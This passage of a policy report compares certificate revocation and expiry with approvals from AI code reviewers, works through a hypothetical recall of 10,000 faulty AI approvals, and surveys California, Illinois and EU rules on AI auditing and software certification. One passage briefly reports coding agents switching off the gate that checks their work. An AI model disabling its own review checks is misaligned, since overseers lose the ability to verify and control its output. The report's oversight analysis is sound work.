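An authority can also be cut off for a technical breach. Firmaprofesional (2026), a Spanish authority, reported that in July Chrome found six of its intermediate certificates in breach of a rule that roots must be used only to secure websites. Firmaprofesional found a seventh in its own review. Chrome set a cut-off date of 30 September, and Firmaprofesional decided to request its root's removal instead of seeking an exemption.

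### Why revocation often fails

Certificate authorities publish revocations in a downloadable list, and some also answer online queries about single certificates. Many programs don't check either source, so revocations have no effect on them. The CA/Browser Forum only advises those who rely on certificates to check.

Browsers that ask the issuing authority whether a certificate has been revoked have traditionally accepted the certificate if no answer came back. Otherwise, a breakdown at one authority would make all its customers' sites unreachable. But an attacker who can intercept a visitor's connection to a bank can usually block the query too, and the browser then accepts the certificate even if it has been revoked.

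Saved answers cause delays too. An authority must publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation, but lists and answers can remain valid for up to ten days. A browser with yesterday's copy may keep accepting a stolen certificate for more than a week.

One remedy is to send revocation data to browsers in advance. Mozilla (2022) described a plan to preload more complete data into Firefox, so that the browser would not depend on an authority's servers during a visit. A company's deployment system could similarly keep its own copy of the list of withdrawn revisions. If the copy is out of date, the system should refuse to install anything, because a late release usually does less harm than a faulty one. Emergency repairs would need a logged exception.

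### Approvals that expire

A certificate expires even if the browser receives no notice of a problem, so the industry is shortening both certificate lifetimes and how long an authority may reuse a domain check. The last column adds the two limits.

| Issued from | Longest lifetime | Oldest domain check allowed at issue | Oldest possible check at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
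| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

If a key leaks at a random point in a certificate's life, the thief can use it for about 199 days on average under the old limit, and for less than 24 days under the final one. Issuers don't have to revoke certificates that last a week or less, since these expire almost as soon as a revocation would take effect.

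Shorter certificate lifetimes mean more frequent renewal, about eight times a year from 2029. If an operator forgets to renew, the site goes down, so short lifetimes are practical only with automatic renewal. From March 2027, Chrome will require the certificate authorities it accepts to support automatic renewal.

A company could let a code approval lapse unless a reviewer examines the code again in its current surroundings. As with certificates, renewal has to be based on fresh evidence. A lapse should block the next release but not stop the running program, because shutting down a product over a late review would usually do more harm than the review could prevent. Anthropic charges $15 to $25 for a typical review, so renewing 1,000 approvals eight times a year would cost $120,000 to $200,000. Most companies would therefore reserve expiring approvals for sensitive code.

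Expiry helps most when facts change, such as how a login system supplies customer numbers. It does little about flaws a reviewer always misses, because the same reviewer will miss them again at renewal. Let's Encrypt's fault persisted for six months, although its certificates lasted three, because every renewal went through the same faulty software. The sites that renewed most often had the most affected certificates.

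### A hypothetical recall of 10,000 approvals

None of the accounts discussed earlier of AI reviewers at Anthropic, Cloudflare, GitHub and OpenAI describes a company reopening a large batch of past approvals. A company may have done so privately. The following example and its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose an AI reviewer has approved 10,000 changes at a large bookkeeping company over six months. A customer then sees a stranger's invoices, and engineers discover that the reviewer often overlooks queries that no longer limit results to the logged-in customer. Like Let's Encrypt, the company should first prevent new errors. It should stop the reviewer from approving changes that affect customer data, though the reviewer can still approve changes to help pages.

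Next, the engineers run the faulty change, and others with the same fault planted in them, through each version of the reviewer that was in use. The version that gave the first 2,500 approvals catches the fault reliably, but the version that gave the other 7,500 doesn't. The engineers search those 7,500 changes and find 1,200 that could affect how the program reads customer data. The search has to examine the changes' code, not just their descriptions, and include doubtful cases.

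Finally, they test all the affected code that is still running by creating two customers and checking whether either can see the other's data. The results determine the order of work:

| Approvals | Number | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Running code that fails the two-customer test | 40 | Roll back or repair within 24 hours |
| Running code that passes, but nobody else checked access to data | 560 | Review again within five days |
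| Running code that passes, and a security engineer checked access at the time | 400 | Review again within a month |
| Code no longer running | 200 | Revoke now, and search the logs for past leaks |
| Faulty version, no effect on customer data | 6,300 | Leave in force, but review a random 3% |
| Earlier version that catches the fault | 2,500 | Leave in force |

Passing the test doesn't prove that a change is safe, because the test may miss a route to the data. But reverting all 1,000 running changes at once would probably break the product, since later work depends on them. The company can instead suspend their approvals, so that the code keeps running but nobody may reuse it elsewhere until someone has reviewed it. The web's rules don't allow suspended certificates, but a company can use suspension if it controls every system that checks its approvals.

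At half an hour each, the 560 urgent reviews would take 280 hours, or a full week for seven engineers. The faulty reviewer shouldn't do them, and neither should another model until it has caught the planted faults. The 3% sample covers 189 of the 6,300 changes. If none of those is faulty, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 100 of the 6,300 are faulty. The sample can therefore check the search, but it can't prove that the rest are safe.

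All this depends on records made at the time of each approval. The company needs to know:

- the exact revision approved, and where it has been running since
- the reviewer's model version, instructions and settings
- which files the reviewer read and which tests it ran
- who else reviewed the change, and what they checked

Certificate authorities have to keep similar evidence. Since July 2026 their logs must show what they validated and by which method, and they must keep the logs for at least two years after a certificate expires. Without the model version or the list of files, the bookkeeping company would have to reopen all 10,000 approvals, which would take 5,000 hours. Bashi could not have reconstructed the details later because the agent transcripts disappeared after about 30 days.

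Missing one kind of fault is a poor reason to retire the reviewer permanently. Let's Encrypt kept the browser makers' trust after a fault that affected millions of certificates, because it disclosed the fault quickly, could list the affected certificates and corrected the cause. The bookkeeping company could restore the reviewer's powers once a new version catches the kind of fault the old one missed, in examples that nobody used to correct the reviewer.

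It should retire the reviewer if the corrected version still misses the fault, or if new blind spots keep turning up that the vendor can't explain. A cut-off date like Entrust's would then be enough, and older approvals would stand unless there was a specific reason to doubt them. The replacement should have to pass the same planted-fault tests.

If someone has tampered with the reviewer's instructions, or the company can't tell which approvals are genuine, the company's position is closer to DigiNotar's. It should stop accepting the reviewer's approvals at once and reopen every approval given since the earliest date the tampering could have begun.

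## Law: who may audit AI developers and certify software products

Browser makers can drop a certificate authority without asking any government, but legislators have begun to regulate who may audit AI developers and who may certify software products. California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 on auditing AI developers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software products, whether people or AI wrote them. None of these laws sets up certification specifically for AI-written code.

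The bookkeeping company uses a coding agent but doesn't develop AI models, so the state laws would barely affect it. But if it sells its program in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act may apply to all its code, including the eleven lines its agent wrote.

### California's register of auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 (reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

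To register under the law, an auditor gives the state its business details, any certifications, the laws it audits under and a description of its methods, but doesn't have to pass an exam. The state publishes this information with a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. A firm that audits how a chatbot company protects children may charge a reasonable fee, but it can't have any other interest or relationship likely to impair its judgment. It can't audit safeguards that it designed or operated. It can't assign anyone to the audit who, as the company's employee, had a material role in the safeguards in the past 12 months. Its auditors can't seek a job with the company during the audit.

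Under AB 1405, auditors can start looking for a job at the company they audited the day after the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from working there for 12 months after the audit. Dropping that rule weakened the law, because an auditor who hopes for a job next month has much the same reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating.

Licensed accountants are exempt from these conflict rules if they follow their own profession's rules on conflicts. AB 1405 has no specific rule on auditors' use of AI, so an audit firm could use Claude to help examine Anthropic's controls.

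Each audit report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, including relevant matters the auditor didn't assess and any gaps in the evidence. Code approvals would be more useful if they included the same information.

SB 813 creates a voluntary designation, "independent verification organization" (IVO), for auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. In setting the criteria, the agency must consider whether the company being assessed controls the IVO. The company may pay the IVO at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result of the assessment.

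Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought forward California's work on independent verification organizations (IVOs). Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) gives 1 May 2027 as the new deadline for the IVO criteria, but it is inconsistent about the deadline for the register, giving both 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stationing IVOs inside leading AI companies.

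Neither law requires any company to have an audit. But SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires independent child safety audits of companies that run chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, expects more such requirements and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

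### How SB 813 changed

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, titled "Multistakeholder regulatory organizations", in February 2025 (Plural Policy, *SB 813*, 2025). Under the bill, these private organizations would have certified AI systems. According to a summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026), certification could have helped protect a developer from liability in a lawsuit over harm caused by its model.

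As of July 2026, the bill would instead have created a seven-member state commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The commission would have written one set of standards for meeting the legal minimum and another for substantially exceeding it. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have assessed systems against the higher standard.

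Under the signed law, the state now approves the assessor but doesn't define what a safe system is. The law has no commission, no two-tier standards and no certificate for AI systems. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed "a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it.

This clause is hard to apply. It doesn't require an IVO to have done the audit, and the law directs the agency to identify existing standards mainly so that it can write criteria for IVOs. A court may have to decide which standards count. The clause could also hurt a developer who ignored a danger that an audit found, because the audit would help the person suing.

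### Illinois makes an audit compulsory

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, goes further than California's law by requiring an annual audit of large frontier developers from 2028. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million the previous year. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls this audit the Act's most significant departure from California's and New York's frontier AI laws.

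The audit checks whether a developer has complied with the Act's main section, which requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are mainly risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer chooses an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety.

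The auditor can see unredacted documents and other material it reasonably needs, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The framework must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. An auditor at Anthropic could therefore reasonably ask whether a coding agent can switch off the gate that checks its work, as agents did at Manji's startup. But at September's rate Anthropic would merge nearly 11 million changes a year, so the auditor could examine only the rules and perhaps a sample of the changes. A clean report wouldn't mean anyone outside the company had checked a particular change.

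| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law | Large frontier developers, every year |
| Who may do the work | Registered auditors | Any auditor, but only designated ones are IVOs | A competent third party |
| What they examine | Controls needed to comply with state law | Risks of an AI system or model | Compliance with the Act's main section |
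| Main limit on payment | Reasonable compensation | Market rate, whatever the result | Any fee, whatever the result |

California can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving notice and a chance to correct or contest the violation. The agency's procedures for IVOs must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses and doubts about competence.

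Neither California law specifies what happens to reports a removed auditor has already issued, and the Illinois audit provisions set no procedure for withdrawing a report. By contrast, browser makers that distrust a certificate authority have to decide whether to accept its old certificates. AB 1405 does require auditors to keep their reports and supporting evidence for ten years, so someone could recheck them.

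The only federal arrangement is a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development, which President Trump said top technology leaders had signed on 29 September (CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

### The dispute over private auditors

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed standards and enough resources for complex audits. The Chamber also argued that a seven-member commission could not have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, one of the trade associations, fears that states will adopt incompatible rules.

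The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, replied that this gap was the reason to act. It wanted independent experts to keep the standards up to date, because statutory technical rules can be obsolete before they take effect. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, liked the idea of the state setting the desired outcomes and accredited experts checking whether AI systems achieve them.

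Few firms will train AI auditors until somebody has to buy audits, and SB 315 creates that demand. But its first audits are due in 2028, and the auditors will probably have to work out many of their methods as they go.

SB 813 now requires working groups to advise on the criteria for IVOs. This partly addresses the Chamber's concern about expertise, but the groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, which the IVOs may later assess. Competitors may check one another's technical claims, but they would all benefit from lenient auditors.

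The objection to payment by the audited company is harder to answer. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry couldn't be expected to "grade its own homework". Under her law, though, a company can still choose and pay its auditor. A ban on fees that depend on the result keeps a harsh report from reducing this year's payment, but the auditor could still lose next year's contract, and a notified body faces the same risk. The PIP case shows how little a certifier may look for when the manufacturer chooses and pays it.

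Anthropic, which would itself be among the audited companies, suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators so that they don't depend on any one developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length from the June 2026 policy framework in which Anthropic made this proposal. Pooled funding would work best if the developer also had no say in which evaluator it got.

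Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants AI regulation modelled on agencies such as the FAA. Qualified third parties would have to test the most powerful models, and a failed test could block or reverse a release. His proposal goes well beyond the California laws. The 737 MAX case suggests that such a regulator would also need enough staff of its own to question what the testers tell it.

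Liability shields could make a weak auditor more harmful. The early version of SB 813 offered developers liability protection if they volunteered for certification, but a developer with a lenient certifier might have gained that protection without making its model safer. The protection had been removed by July 2026, and the opponents on the committee's list were all business groups. The signed law's approach is better because a person harmed by an AI system can still argue in court that the audit was poor.

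### Which software products need an outside assessor

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. It excludes products regulated by certain other EU safety laws, such as medical devices and certified aviation equipment. If the bookkeeping company sells a desktop or phone app, the Act also covers the server functions that the app needs, which would include the invoice query. A service that customers use only through a website is generally outside the Act.

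The maker of an ordinary product assesses it, signs a declaration that it meets the Act's security requirements and adds the CE mark. The rules are stricter where a security failure could do more damage:

| Category | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Bookkeeping programs, games | The maker |
| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers, operating systems | The maker, if it fully applies recognised standards or holds a suitable EU cybersecurity certificate; otherwise an outside body |
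| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual computers | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | An outside body, under an EU certification scheme if the Commission requires it |

Makers of important open-source products can assess them themselves if they publish the technical documentation.

The outside body is usually a notified body, which the maker chooses and pays, as in the medical device system. It can examine one version of the product, or approve and periodically audit the maker's whole system for designing, developing and testing products. The second route suits a company whose AI agents change the code many times a day. The notified body would then also examine the company's review gate.

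As adopted, the Act applies in stages. The rules on notified bodies took effect on 11 June 2026 and the duty to report security problems on 11 September 2026. The remaining requirements, including those on assessment, follow on 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then must meet these remaining requirements only if the maker substantially modifies them afterwards, but the reporting duty covers older products too.

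### When an update needs a new assessment

A change to a product already on the market is a "substantial modification" if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the purpose for which the maker assessed the product. The maker must then assess the product again. This rule applies regardless of how many lines changed or whether a person or an agent wrote them.

Security updates that reduce risk without changing the product's purpose don't normally count, and neither do small visual changes. But if an agent added a feature that let customers upload spreadsheets, attackers would have a new way in, and the company would probably need a new assessment.

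The rule is harder to apply to the invoice fix. Done properly, the fix restores missing invoices without changing the program's purpose or security, so the existing assessment stands. The faulty version lets customers see one another's data, which affects compliance and makes the change substantial. But the company would know this only if it noticed the missing condition, and then it would fix the query instead of reassessing the product. The rule therefore works for planned changes but can't replace a review that finds unplanned ones.

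Other companies can also take on the maker's duties. A consultancy that had an agent add a payroll module to the program and then sold the result would be responsible for that part, or for the whole product if the module affected the product's overall security.

### What the Act asks of a maker whose product AI wrote

The Act treats a company as the manufacturer if it develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and sells it under its own name. The bookkeeping company therefore can't pass these duties to the supplier of its coding agent. It doesn't have to record which lines an AI wrote or have a person read them all, but it does have to:

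- assess the product's security risks and keep that assessment up to date
- release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- check the outside components it uses and list at least the main ones
- document how it designed, developed and tested the product
- fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally of at least five years

Agents make it harder to comply with parts of the Act. The company has to check any library that an agent adds, but Copilot doesn't review dependency files. The company must also keep its technical documentation for at least ten years, far longer than Claude Code keeps its transcripts. The company might need those transcripts to explain why its agent designed a feature a certain way, although the Act doesn't require them.

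An agent can also draft the risk assessment, but the company still signs the declaration. A breach of the main duties can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company whose staff don't understand the code would take a considerable risk by signing.

### Taking a product off the market

If the company learns that its program doesn't comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall the program. It must also report any vulnerability that someone is actively exploiting, or any severe security incident, within 24 hours of learning of it, and give more detail within 72 hours. A customer who accidentally saw a stranger's invoices may not have exploited anything, but a leak of many customers' financial data could well count as a severe incident.

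National market surveillance authorities can investigate a product that appears to pose a significant security risk. If the product breaks the rules, they can order the maker to fix it, stop selling it or recall it. If the maker doesn't act, they can restrict or ban sales. They can also act against a product that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. A notified body that issued a certificate must suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the maker fails to correct a breach.

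Recalling a download makes little sense, so an authority would more likely order the company to correct the bookkeeping app with an update and stop selling the app until the update was ready. The company could repair the query on its server within minutes, but a fault in the app would remain on customers' computers until they installed the update.
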